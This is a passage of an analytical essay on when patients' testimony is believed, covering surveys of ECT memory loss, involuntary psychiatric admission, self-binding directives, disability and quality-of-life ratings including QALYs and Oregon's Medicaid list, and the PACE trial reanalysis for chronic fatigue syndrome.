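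Patients were less likely to say that ECT had helped them when other patients ran the study, according to the BMJ press release *Many patients are not satisfied with electroconvulsive therapy* (2003). One possible explanation is that patients may not want to tell the doctor who treated them that the treatment failed, while a patients' organisation may attract people whom ECT has harmed. The proportion reporting persistent memory loss ranged from 29% to 55%, but it did not seem to depend on who ran the study, which makes these reports harder to attribute to the loyalties of either side. Rose and colleagues concluded that the College's statement was unfounded.

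Only seven of the reports met the review's criteria for studying memory loss, and critics have found fault with most of them. They say three did not wait the six months after treatment that the review required, and two recruited from user or advocacy groups, which the critics consider generally hostile to ECT. The 55% figure came from people treated in the 1970s with a form of current that doctors no longer use. *A response to yet another defence of ECT*, by opponents of the treatment, replies that the four studies that asked directly about lasting memory loss still gave figures between 29% and 55%. The largest had 418 participants, most of them treated more than six years earlier, and 40% reported permanent loss of past memories.

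Memory tests have since supported the patients' main claim. Mathiassen, Semkovska and colleagues, in *Autobiographical memory after electroconvulsive therapy*, combined nine studies that asked patients about their own lives before and after ECT and compared their answers with those of people who had not had it. The patients' recall worsened more, by a little over half a standard deviation. The loss was large when doctors placed electrodes on both sides of the head and small when they used only the right side. Four of the studies followed patients for six months or more. Average scores had not recovered in any of the four, although in two the remaining gap between patients and controls could have been due to chance. Studies that found a larger effect also seemed more likely to be published, so the true effect may be smaller.

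How researchers question patients also matters. *Cognitive side-effects of electroconvulsive therapy* reports that detailed questionnaires about everyday lapses match test results poorly. When researchers asked whether ECT had helped or hurt a person's memory, the answers did correspond to the loss of personal memories. Patients may therefore be more reliable about whether they have lost part of their past than about how often they now forget everyday things.

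Whether the treatment was worth it is much less clear. Griffiths and O'Neill-Kerr (2019), in *Patients', Carers', and the Public's Perspectives on Electroconvulsive Therapy*, concluded that most recipients view it positively. In a Royal College survey, 77% said ECT had helped them, but according to *A Survey of 1144 ECT Recipients, Family Members and Friends*, the form had no option for saying it had made things worse. Harrop, Cunliffe and colleagues (2026) reported an online survey that did include this option in *An international survey of the relatives and friends of electroconvulsive therapy recipients*. Of the 286 people who responded, 45% said the original problem had improved and 42% said it had got worse. People with a grievance are more likely to seek out a survey like that, so neither figure is a good estimate for patients in general.

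The review by Rose and colleagues affected policy. It was one of two that informed the 2003 appraisal of ECT by NICE, which advises the health service in England. According to *Patients' and carers' perspectives on ECT*, NICE recommended the treatment only for illness that was life-threatening or had not responded to anything else.

### Asking patients afterwards

The claim that patients refuse hospital because an acute illness has temporarily taken away their insight can be tested. If it is true, most should agree with their admission once they have recovered. The psychiatrist Alan Stone called the strongest version the "thank you" theory, which holds that patients will later be grateful that doctors overrode their refusals.

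Gardner and colleagues tested it by interviewing patients again a few weeks after discharge, when nobody was compelling them to have treatment. Of the 64 re-interviewed patients who had denied needing hospital at admission, 33 (52%) now said they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had agreed at admission that they needed it changed their minds. If people had been answering at random, about as many would have moved in each direction, so this was a real shift towards the doctors' view.

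However, the 64 included people who had entered hospital voluntarily despite thinking they didn't need to. Among those whom doctors had committed, 61% still thought they had not needed to be there. Patients who had felt coerced were also less likely to change their minds, and few of them seemed grateful. On average, patients reported as much coercion after discharge as they had at admission, and their feelings about the experience had not improved. This counts against the suspicion that a better mood had made them judge everything more favourably. It also shows that a person can accept that she needed hospital and still resent the people who forced her to go.

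Two larger studies included only involuntary patients and asked them to rate their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). In the European study, Priebe and colleagues interviewed 2,326 patients in 11 countries. Of those they could find again, 55% gave a rating above the midpoint after one month and 63% after three. Across countries, the figures ranged from 39% to 71% at one month and from 46% to 86% at three.

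Differences in diagnosis, symptoms and social circumstances did not account for this variation. The researchers noticed that patients were most positive in countries whose laws protected them best, such as Slovakia and Germany, and most negative in England, whose law protected them least. They made this comparison after seeing the results and called it speculative. But if approval depends even partly on the country, it must reflect not only whether patients needed to be in hospital but also what happened to them there, or how people in that country tend to answer such questions.

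*Patients' views and readmissions 1 year after involuntary hospitalisation* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, 2009) found that only 40% of the involuntary patients it studied in England considered their admission justified a year later. Patients who had been functioning better when they were admitted were less likely to approve, as one would expect if some of them had not needed to be there. Those who were unhappy with their treatment in the first week were also less likely to approve, and more likely to return to hospital involuntarily. Their early complaints predicted what happened better than diagnosis or symptoms did, though staff might easily have dismissed them as part of the illness.

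These percentages are weak evidence about the patients who did not answer. Of the 1,570 eligible patients in the English study, 778 agreed to a first interview and 396 took part in a second a year later. If everyone the researchers missed had disapproved, the approval rate would have been about 10%, and if they had all approved, about 85%. Neither extreme is likely, but people who feel that a hospital wronged them may well avoid researchers who approach them through that hospital. In the European study, also, only half of the eligible patients took part in the first interview.

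There is also no obvious moment at which a patient's opinion becomes final. In 20 English hospitals, 45% of patients approved after one month and 50% after three, but the national figure at one year was 40%. The people who answered were not exactly the same each time, so the decline may not be real. If it is, patients may see their treatment more clearly at a distance, or they may forget how ill they were.

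The question also combines two judgements: how coercion affected the patient, and whether a gentler approach would have worked. Katsakou and colleagues reported in 2011 that patients with mixed feelings believed they had needed urgent treatment and that hospital had prevented further harm, but thought a shorter voluntary stay or help at home might have been enough. Those who called the admission wrong also thought less coercive help would have worked. Patients were best placed to say how coercion had affected them, but judging the alternative was partly a prediction, which both they and their doctors could get wrong.

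The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, thinks a patient's later approval does not cancel the earlier refusal, though if enough patients come to approve, it suggests that doctors were right not to give refusals too much weight. That is a reasonable way to judge a policy, but it doesn't help much with a patient who is refusing now, because a doctor cannot tell whether she will later approve. If she does, she may have learned in hospital the doctors' explanation of what happened, and her approval would then partly repeat their opinion.

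### Instructions to one's future self

Some patients would like to decide beforehand whether their refusal of treatment should count. In a self-binding directive, a person who is well instructs clinicians to treat them in a future episode even if they refuse at the time. These directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until they had sailed past the Sirens. They suit bipolar disorder because severe episodes tend to recur, with periods of recovery in between.

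In 2017, Gergel and colleagues surveyed people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Of 932 respondents with a bipolar diagnosis, 719 (77%) thought a "self-binding statement" was definitely or probably a good idea, and 90 (10%) thought it was not. The researchers analysed written explanations from 565 people, including 463 supporters. Of these supporters, 411 (89%) said that their thinking was distorted when they were unwell. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment sooner or reducing the risk of suicide.

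Supporters often described such an instruction as a way of taking control. "I give mental health staff permission to section me if needed," one wrote, using the British term for detention under mental health law, and added that this gave the power back. About a third of supporters had been detained, compared with a quarter of opponents, so the support did not come mainly from people who didn't know what they were agreeing to.

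The survey is weak evidence of how common this view is. The charity sent it to 20,134 people, and only 5.6% completed it or a parallel version for carers. Respondents were first told that some people think such a statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. They were also asked whether a care plan should be "respected" even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. The question did not mention force, and some respondents might have answered differently if it had.

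The large majority in favour does not refute the opponents' reasons. One opponent enjoyed mania, was productive during it and did not want it treated, but expected no psychiatrist to believe this. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed the right to make bad decisions. A third feared what her controlling family might do with a document that bound her. About half of the opponents had practical worries, such as changing their minds while well and forgetting to update the directive.

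A directive does offer a way around the problem of insight. Normally the psychiatrist decides that a patient's disagreement doesn't count, but with a directive the patient decides this in advance, using her own knowledge of what happens to her. Anyone who values their mania can decline to sign. A directive is better evidence of what the patient wants than approval obtained after treatment, because the treatment it covers cannot yet have shaped her opinion, although earlier treatment may have.

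The difficulty returns when somebody has to decide whether the episode has begun. If she says that she is well and has changed her mind, she may be right, or she may be manic. Legal writers have worried about this more than respondents did. Only 12 respondents said they were concerned that clinicians might act while the patient could still decide, and most respondents seemed confident that the change would be obvious. They may be right about severe episodes, but a directive is meant to allow early treatment, when the signs are least clear.

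### The disability convention

In 2014 the United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the disability convention, took a position that would make much of this unlawful. In its first General Comment, it rejected letting other people make decisions for someone they judge unable to decide. It called for an end to involuntary treatment and to assessments of mental capacity, a concept it regards as flawed and controversial. It also said that everyone with a disability has the right to plan in advance.

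The way doctors judge insight gives the committee a good argument. The profession that wants to treat a patient usually also decides whether she is able to refuse, and it may treat her refusal as evidence that she isn't. Abolishing the assessment would prevent doctors from wrongly overruling competent patients on these grounds, but it would also require them to respect a refusal from someone who later says she was unable to make that decision.

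Gergel and colleagues, who include psychiatrists, lawyers and people with experience of bipolar disorder, object that the committee's position doesn't reflect what many patients want. Their survey respondents accepted that they sometimes lose the ability to decide, and many asked others to act when this happens. This is good evidence against the claim that overriding a refusal always goes against a person's wishes. If a woman has asked doctors to ignore what she says when manic, doctors who respect her refusal during an episode are disregarding what she asked for when well. But a survey cannot refute a claim about rights, because most people's willingness to give up a protection does not oblige the rest to do so.

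The committee's support for advance planning could accommodate some of these requests. A person could name a trigger in her directive, such as three nights without sleep, so that nobody had to assess her general ability to decide. But doctors would still have to treat her over her protests, which seems hard to reconcile with a complete ban on involuntary treatment. Self-binding directives also don't help someone in a first episode, who has never had reason to write one. Doctors must still either accept that person's refusal, which may come from the illness, or override it when it may be sound.

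Legislators have taken up the less controversial half of the committee's position. By 2021, India and parts of Australia had added advance decisions to their mental health laws, and some jurisdictions in Europe, North America and Australasia had provided for self-binding directives. Mental health law in the countries of the United Kingdom still permitted detention on the basis of disorder and risk, whether or not the patient was able to decide. Louisiana requires a clinician to certify that people have capacity before they can write an advance directive about psychiatric treatment, but does not require this for directives about physical illness.

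## Physical disability and the quality of life that outsiders misjudge

Psychiatrists who say that a patient lacks insight think she is ill and doesn't recognise it. With physical disability, people seldom dispute the condition itself. A paralysed man and his doctor agree that he cannot walk, but they may disagree about whether he has a good life. The disputed judgement is that a life with a serious disability must be a bad one, which implies that a disabled person who claims to be happy is deceiving other people or himself.

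### The size of the gap

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outside observers would think their daily lives undesirable. Far fewer such answers would be enough to refute the claim that a disabled life must be bad. But nearly half did not rate their lives this highly, and the study had no non-disabled participants in similar circumstances to compare them with.

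Locked-in syndrome is a harder test. It usually follows a brainstem stroke and leaves people conscious and able to think but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one (54%) replied, and 65 gave answers complete enough to analyse. These 65 rated their lives on a scale from −5, the worst period they had ever known, to +5, the best period before they became ill. Forty-seven (72%) chose zero or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 (28%) chose a negative number, with a median of −4.

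Those 47 people were 28% of the members who received the questionnaire, and those who didn't reply may have been less happy. People who replied but skipped the quality-of-life questions were in more pain than the rest. Respondents also needed a helper to fill in the form, and it is hard to tell the person who looks after you that you are miserable. Bruno and colleagues accept that most of these biases would make the group look happier than it was.

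Their respondents' other answers are harder to interpret. Only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important. 58% said they would not want doctors to resuscitate them after a cardiac arrest, including about half of the happy group. Someone can be content with his life and still not want to be resuscitated, but the form asked only for a yes or no, so their reasons are unknown. Of the 59 who answered a question about euthanasia, four wanted it.

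Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*, surveyed 714 American physicians in seven specialties, with a response rate of 61%. Of these physicians, 82.4% said that people with "significant disability" have a worse quality of life overall than nondisabled people. Only 56.5% strongly agreed that they welcomed disabled patients into their practices.

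The 82.4% figure doesn't by itself show that the doctors were wrong, though many people quote it as a measure of prejudice. It combines those who answered "a little worse" with those who answered "a lot worse". A doctor could believe that disabled people are slightly less happy on average, perhaps because many are poor or in pain, without thinking that any particular patient has a bad life. Iezzoni and colleagues did not ask disabled people the same question or examine whether the doctors' opinions affected how they treated patients.

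Better evidence comes from studies in which patients and outsiders rate the same condition. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999), an advocacy document, cites a 1994 study of people paralysed by injuries high in the spinal cord. In that study, 86% of the patients rated their quality of life as average or better, but only 17% of emergency staff thought they would do so if they had the same injury. According to *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023), a review of the research, even caregivers and relatives assume that locked-in patients have a worse quality of life than the patients themselves report.

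### Measuring moods through the day

We can't tell from the gap who is mistaken. Disabled people may exaggerate how happy they are or mean something different by "good", or outsiders may fail to foresee how far people adapt.

Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tried to separate these explanations by studying people with kidney failure, who spent about three hours, three times a week, attached to a machine that filtered their blood. The researchers matched 49 of these patients with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments, usually once every 90 minutes during the day. Each time, they rated their mood just before the beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). This method leaves little room for faulty memory. Patients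 replied 39 times on average, and it is harder to keep up a brave face that often in a week than in one interview.

| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined for life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

Measured mood did not differ statistically significantly between the dialysis patients and the healthy people, though the study could easily have missed a small difference. Healthy people expected to feel bad on average if they were on dialysis, but the patients felt fairly good. The patients' recollections of the week matched their measured moods, so they were not exaggerating when they looked back.

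Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and happier patients might have been more willing to carry the device. However, the researchers also gave a short questionnaire to many of those who declined, and their average mood was 0.74. This makes serious selection bias less likely, though a single question answered during dialysis is a cruder measure than a week of mood reports prompted by the device.

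Riis and colleagues concluded that the patients had largely adapted. The evidence is that the patients' moods were close to those of similar healthy people, although one would expect kidney failure to have worsened their moods at first. The researchers did not observe adaptation directly, because they had not measured anyone's mood before the illness. Patients who had been on dialysis for longer also did not report better moods, perhaps because everyone had been on it for at least three months and many had been ill for years before that.

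The patients seem to have made a mistake too. They estimated that they would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above what healthy people reported. Riis and colleagues take this to mean that the patients did not realise how far they had adapted. If so, they were reliable about how they felt but not about how they would have felt without the illness, much as other people's testimony is more reliable about their experience than about its causes.

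Alternatively, the patients may have changed how they used the scale. If illness had lowered their standards, they might call a mood "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". They would then report the same numbers as healthy people while feeling worse, and they would also rate imagined good health unusually high, which they did. Riis and colleagues could not rule this out, but they doubted it because, in their other research, the gap between patients and outsiders was larger when the points on the scale were clearly defined. However, in *It must be awful for them*, Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues found that raters' own health and the context of the task affect their ratings, so scale use probably explains part of the gap in some surveys.

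A change in the standard of comparison is unlikely to explain the whole gap between what patients report and what healthy people predict. If the patients were as unhappy as predicted, they would have to be calling unpleasant moods pleasant. The locked-in respondents also had a fixed point of comparison, since the top of their scale was the best time in their lives before they became ill. A man who rates himself +3 on that scale has not simply stopped comparing himself with people who can walk, although he may misremember how happy he used to be.

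### Why former patients disagree with current ones

Another way of measuring quality of life, the time trade-off, avoids words like "pleasant". People say how much of their remaining life they would give up to be in full health. Someone who thinks eight healthy years are worth as much as ten years with a condition values life with that condition at 0.8.

In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Dylan Smith and colleagues used this method with 195 people who had been given a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, where a bag collects the waste. Surgeons had later reversed the operation for 100 of them. These former patients gave life with a colostomy a much lower value than current patients did, though both groups had lived with one.

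Current patients may be making the best of things and overrating their lives, or former patients may have forgotten how well they coped and remember mainly the bag. The survey alone cannot show which is true, because it did not follow the same people through the operation and its reversal.

It is also possible that both groups were right about their own experience. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed colostomy patients for six months, starting a week after surgery. Those with permanent colostomies adapted, but those who could hope for a reversal did not. A person waiting for a colostomy to end has less reason to get used to it. The former patients in the earlier survey had all had temporary colostomies, so they may accurately remember a worse time than many current patients are having. In that case, their memories are a poor guide to life with a permanent colostomy.

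Outsiders can also be too optimistic about life with a condition. In *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) found that people with pain valued life with pain lower than people without it did. The researchers had expected this because pain, unlike wheelchair use, has no clear outward sign. The finding counts against the theory that patients always overstate their quality of life to seem brave, since people in pain would have the same motive to do so. It also means that raising all outsiders' estimates would not correct them.

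Bruno and colleagues found that people who had lived with locked-in syndrome for longer were happier. They suggested that doctors should propose a delay when someone newly paralysed asks to die, because well-being may take as long as a year to settle. The long-term patients may have been happier because they had adapted, or because unhappy patients had died sooner. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a study in which another team questioned 39 locked-in patients again six years after a first survey. Nearly 75% reported a quality of life that was stable or better. This suggests that decline over time is uncommon, but the follow-up left out anyone who had died or could no longer answer.

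There is a good case for telling a newly paralysed man that many people in his position later report being happy. It is harder to justify making him wait if he wants to die. Everyone in the French sample had been locked in for more than a year, so the survey doesn't show how many people who want to die in the first month will later be glad to have lived. Some will still be miserable after a year of waiting, and they will have spent it in a condition they wanted to escape.

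### Contentment and narrowed options

Even if disabled people report their moods accurately and outsiders predict those moods badly, a critic can still ask whether contentment shows that a life is going well. This is the objection from adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited options.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox believes this, but he would probably want the grapes if he could get them. Elster distinguished this unconscious adjustment from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have. He thought we can be more confident that constraint did not produce a want when the person was free to choose otherwise. Most disabled people cannot choose not to be disabled, so they cannot offer this reassurance.

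Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting poverty learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of how deprived they are. Martha Nussbaum made a similar point about undernourished women in India who did not see their condition as wrong until they learned it could be different. Both proposed judging how well people live partly by what they can do and be. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes moving freely from place to place. On her approach, a man with locked-in syndrome lacks something important even if he is happy, and his government should provide what help it can.

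The objection becomes more pressing when Bruno and colleagues explain why most of their patients were happy. They suggest that happy patients have reordered their needs and values, while unhappy ones cannot let go of what they wanted before. Admirers would call this change wisdom, but a critic could say that the happy patients have just stopped wanting what they can no longer have.

Elizabeth Barnes replies, most fully in *The Minority Body* (2016), that this reasoning assumes what it is supposed to prove. Everyone adjusts their wants to their circumstances, and we normally call the result a distortion only when we already think the circumstances are bad. A gay man who grew up in a hostile town and now values being gay has also adjusted to something he did not choose, but few people would now dismiss his contentment as adaptive. Critics need independent evidence that disability is bad for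 disabled people before singling out their satisfaction as suspect. If they merely assume it, Barnes argues, they commit a testimonial injustice.

Her reply succeeds against anyone who disbelieves disabled people only because they have adapted. It does not establish her larger view that physical disability is a difference like sex or sexuality, which may bring particular losses but does not in itself make people worse off. The dialysis patients were about as happy as healthy people, but they still thought they would have been happier without the disease. They may have been wrong about that, but someone who defends disabled people's testimony cannot cite the patients' good moods and ignore their stated preference for health.

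People who become disabled as adults, including those who are locked-in, also know what life is like without the disability because they lived that way for years, whereas the women in Nussbaum's example did not know that life could be otherwise. They may have lost wants they once had, but nobody can dismiss their contentment as ignorance of the alternative. This argument does not extend to people disabled from birth, though they have always lived among people without disabilities and have seldom lacked information about what they are missing.

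In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader gives a narrower account, on which a preference should worry us only if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that obstruct flourishing, and would probably change under better conditions. Khader denies that people with such preferences have lost the ability to think for themselves. The preference usually concerns one part of a person's life. An outsider who suspects one should talk to the person and try to widen their options, without assuming he knows what they really want.

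Applied to disability, Khader's test separates contentment with the impairment from contentment with bad arrangements. A man with locked-in syndrome may say he is happy at home and doesn't need to go out. If he has no suitable van, his relatives can get him one and see whether he changes his mind. If he starts going out every day, his earlier preference was probably adaptive, but that doesn't discredit his statement that his life is worth living. The French survey gives some reason to try this, since unhappy respondents were more often dissatisfied with their mobility and recreation. The test is harder to apply to the impairment itself, because nobody can restore the use of his limbs to see whether he changes his mind.

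### Oregon's ranked list

Public officials have to put numbers on these disagreements when they decide which treatments to fund. In the early 1990s Oregon planned to rank treatments for particular conditions and stop paying for those ranked below a cut-off under Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for people on low incomes. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the state would use the savings to cover everyone below the poverty line, adding 120,000 people to the programme.

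The ranking drew partly on a telephone survey that asked 1,001 Oregonians what they thought the quality of life would be with various conditions, according to *Who gets to live?*, a critical article. Oregon needed federal permission for the plan, and on 3 August 1992 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused it. In explaining the refusal, HHS (1992) argued that the plan was based substantially on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than another person's. That would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act, which had come into effect the month before.

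HHS relied on research showing that people without a disability systematically undervalue life with one. Oregon's commission had noticed that people who had experienced a health problem thought it less severe than people who hadn't did. The state's lawyers did not deny that the survey introduced bias, but said its effect was limited. HHS replied with the state's own figures, which showed that replacing every survey value with 0.5 would move more than 120 services at least 30 places on the list, and one of them 161 places.

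This calculation shows that the survey mattered, but not how much of its effect came from bias. Replacing every answer with 0.5 also discards whatever the public got right, for instance that some conditions are more painful than others. Oregon could have tested for bias more directly by substituting the ratings of people who had the conditions and seeing which treatments changed rank.

HHS instead told Oregon to redo the ranking without starting from the survey. It also objected to the commissioners' adjustments, which had favoured treatments that restored health and independence. HHS would not accept any method that deliberately rationed care by linking disability with quality of life, so a list based on disabled people's ratings might also have failed. Oregon revised its plan and HHS approved it in March 1993, though federal officials still had concerns about the disability law and asked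 for further changes, as NASHP's *Breakthrough or Barrier?* records.

### Whose ratings enter the sums

Many health economists compare treatments using quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poorer health as a fraction, usually based on people's ratings. Riis and colleagues cite a 1978 study in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 and healthy people put it at 0.39. If these ratings were used as weights, ten years of life on dialysis would count as 5.6 QALYs by the patients' ratings and 3.9 by the healthy people's.

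A cure, by contrast, is worth more by the public's ratings. If a patient would live ten years anyway, restoring full health for that time would gain 4.4 QALYs by the patients' ratings and 6.1 by the public's. Accepting disabled people's own ratings therefore raises the calculated value of keeping them alive and lowers the calculated value of curing them. A patient who wants both a longer life and a cure has reason to be wary of either set of ratings.

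American law has mostly dealt with the first problem by restricting the discount. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide coverage. HHS's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024) introduced a broader rule, which took effect in July 2024. Under the section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Value assessment methods* (2024), organisations that receive HHS money may not use any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny people care or give them unequal access to it.

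Analysts can still use other measures. Families USA's *QALY Comment* (2024), written about the proposed version of the rule, names one that gives every added year of life equal value, whatever the patient's disability. No one's ratings affect the value of those extra years, so there is no dispute about whose ratings to use for them. Ratings still matter for treatments that improve life without extending it, and the rule does not specify whether they should come from patients or the public.

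HHS has since revisited other parts of the same regulations. It issued a proposal on gender dysphoria in December 2025, and its *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postpones deadlines for accessible websites and apps. In 2024 the House passed a bill to extend Medicare's ban to other federal programmes. The bill had not become law when two former members of Congress argued for it in Roll Call's *Congress should ban metric that devalues people with disabilities* (2026). In June 2026 a Senate committee voted 22 to 0 for a separate bill that would stop hospitals from refusing organ transplants solely because of a disability, according to McDermott+ (2026).

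Economists still dispute whether QALYs disadvantage disabled people. ISPOR's *New Study Sheds Light on QALY and Disability Debate* (2026) announced research that found no evidence that they inherently do. That may be true across a whole health budget, where a low quality-of-life rating raises the value of some treatments and lowers the value of others. But it would not help a dialysis patient whose insurer counted ten more years of her life as 3.9 QALYs when deciding whether to pay for them.

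## Chronic fatigue syndrome and the charge of mistaken illness beliefs

Doctors who doubt that disabled people are happy rarely doubt those people's accounts of their symptoms, but people with myalgic encephalomyelitis, also called chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), have had more trouble being believed. They say that exertion makes them worse. For many years, an influential group of clinicians held that this belief was mistaken and helped keep them ill.

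### Fear of activity as the explanation

The illness causes profound fatigue that sleep doesn't relieve, often with pain and poor concentration. Its hallmark is post-exertional malaise, in which symptoms worsen after an effort the person would once have managed easily. According to *Initial findings from the DecodeME genome-wide association study* (2025), the worsening typically starts 12 to 48 hours after the effort and can last for weeks. Only about 5% of people recover fully. Doctors have no test for the illness and do not know its cause, and some researchers think ME and CFS are different illnesses.

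In *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome*, Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues (2018) summarise the clinicians' model, which they criticise. In this model, the patient has become unfit through inactivity and has no ongoing major disease. When she tries to do more, she feels ordinary tiredness and stiffness but takes them as signs that she is still ill. She then watches her symptoms more closely, grows afraid of activity and does less.

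Clinicians based two treatments on this model. In graded exercise therapy (GET), the patient chooses an activity such as walking and gradually does more of it under supervision. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) also encourages her to do more, but mainly addresses her fears about exercise and her beliefs about the illness. One manual told patients that "there is nothing to stop your body from gaining strength and fitness".

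On this model, a patient who says that Monday's walk put her in bed on Wednesday is showing the misinterpretation that keeps her ill. But she would say the same if she had a disease that exertion aggravates, so her report does little to show which explanation is right. Psychiatrists who attribute a patient's denial to lack of insight face a similar problem. The model does predict, though, that if only unfitness and fear are keeping patients ill, many of those who gradually do more should get well.

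### The PACE trial

A large British trial called PACE tested both treatments and published its main results in 2011. Its investigators had tried to win patients' confidence. White, Chalder and Sharpe (2015) recall in *The planning, implementation and publication of a complex intervention trial* that the charity Action for ME helped develop the design and that its chief executive sat on the management committee. Surveys of the charity's members had suggested that pacing (matching activity to the energy available) helped most, so the trial included a version of it.

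The investigators recruited 641 adults from six clinics in England and Scotland and randomly assigned them to four groups. Everyone received specialist medical care, which included general advice and medicines for problems such as pain and insomnia. One group received only this care, while each of the others also had up to 15 sessions of CBT, GET or adaptive pacing therapy. Patients could enter if disabling fatigue had been their main symptom for at least six months, whether or not they had post-exertional malaise.

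A year after joining the trial, patients in all four groups reported less fatigue and better physical function, and those given CBT or GET improved more. By the definition in the 2011 paper, 59% of the CBT group and 61% of the GET group had improved, compared with 45% of those who received medical care alone. Pacing did no better than medical care alone, which is evidence against the view of the charity's members, at least for the version of pacing tested.

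A second paper, *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial* (White, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2013), reported that 22% of patients had recovered after CBT and 22% after GET, compared with 8% after pacing and 7% after medical care alone. But the investigators had loosened the criteria for recovery set out in their published 2007 protocol.

The change in the physical function threshold shows how much easier it became to count as recovered. Patients rated their physical function from 0 to 100, and the protocol required a score of at least 85 for recovery. White and colleagues lowered this to 60, explaining that about half of the working-age population would fall short of 85. They calculated the new threshold by subtracting one standard deviation, 24, from the average score of a sample of English adults, 84. That method suits scores spread evenly around the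 average, but most healthy people score close to 100. The sample also included old and chronically ill people, who lowered the average and widened the spread.

Patients needed a physical function score of 65 or less to enter the trial, so someone could enter at 65, fall to 60 and still count as having normal function. To be classed as "recovered", patients also had to meet the other criteria, but the investigators had relaxed those too.

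### Alem Matthees's request

Critics of the trial wanted to know what results the original definitions would have given. Earlier requests for information had failed. In 2013 a tribunal refused to release committee minutes, ruling that academic freedom took priority (ME Association, *‘Academic freedom’ overrides individual concerns in PACE Trial tribunal*, 2013). Another person asked Queen Mary University of London, which held the data, when the recovery criteria had changed. The university called the request vexatious, and the Information Commissioner agreed in March 2015 (ICO, *Queen Mary University of London*, 2015).

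Alem Matthees, a patient in Australia, had asked in March 2014 for a spreadsheet of anonymised scores, with one row for each participant. The university refused this too, but in October 2015 the ICO ordered it to comply. The university appealed. *Tribunal orders release of PACE Trial data* (Eliot Smith, 2016) reports that the university brought lawyers and witnesses to a three-day hearing in London, while Matthees had no lawyer and took part only in writing.

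The university argued that the data were confidential, that activists might identify participants, and that releasing the data could put people off joining future trials. According to *Disclosure of clinical trial data ordered*, by the solicitors Stevens & Bolton, the university's own expert accepted that the requested data alone could not identify anyone. He suggested that activists might combine them with health service records. This would have required a health service employee to break the rules, and the tribunal called the idea "implausible". The university had already shared trial data with other scientists.

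The tribunal dismissed the appeal in August 2016 by two votes to one. Queen Mary University of London maintained that it had sought controlled access, under which researchers sign a confidentiality agreement and settle their statistical plan beforehand. Matthees wanted to follow the investigators' own plan, though such controls are a reasonable safeguard against people who search data for the answer they want. The university released the data in September, on the last day it could have appealed, according to MEAction's *QMUL releases the PACE data* (2016).

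### Recovery under the two definitions

Matthees and Tom Kindlon of the Irish ME/CFS Association then worked with academics, including a psychologist and a biostatistician, on the reanalysis by Wilshire and colleagues. They applied the protocol's definitions as closely as the data allowed.

| | Protocol of 2007 | Paper of 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical function (0 to 100) | At least 85 | At least 60 |
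| Fatigue | At most 3 of 11 items worse than before the illness | At most 18 points out of 33 |
| Overall health | "Very much better" | "Much better" or "very much better" |
| Diagnosis | Meets none of three case definitions | No longer meets the trial's entry definition |
| Recovered after CBT | 7% | 22% |
| Recovered after GET | 4% | 22% |
| Recovered after medical care alone | 3% | 7% |

The recalculated rates count patients with missing data as not recovered, but White and colleagues left them out. Leaving them out of the reanalysis too gives 8%, 5% and 3%, so missing data explain little of the difference between the columns. Under the protocol's definition, the differences between the groups could easily have been due to chance.

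The results for improvement, the trial's original main outcome, held up better. By the protocol's definition, 20% of patients improved with CBT, 21% with GET and 10% with medical care alone. The investigators had posted the same figures on a university website shortly before releasing the data, so readers did not have to rely on the patients' calculations.

Wilshire and colleagues concluded that neither therapy was significantly better than medical care alone, but that depends on how many comparisons one corrects for. The p-values were 0.015 for CBT and 0.010 for GET. Neither is significant after correcting for the six comparisons listed in the protocol, which lowers the threshold to 0.008, but both are if one corrects for two, as the investigators think appropriate, which gives a threshold of 0.025. The therapies therefore probably led about one extra patient in ten to report a substantial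 improvement.

### The investigators' defence

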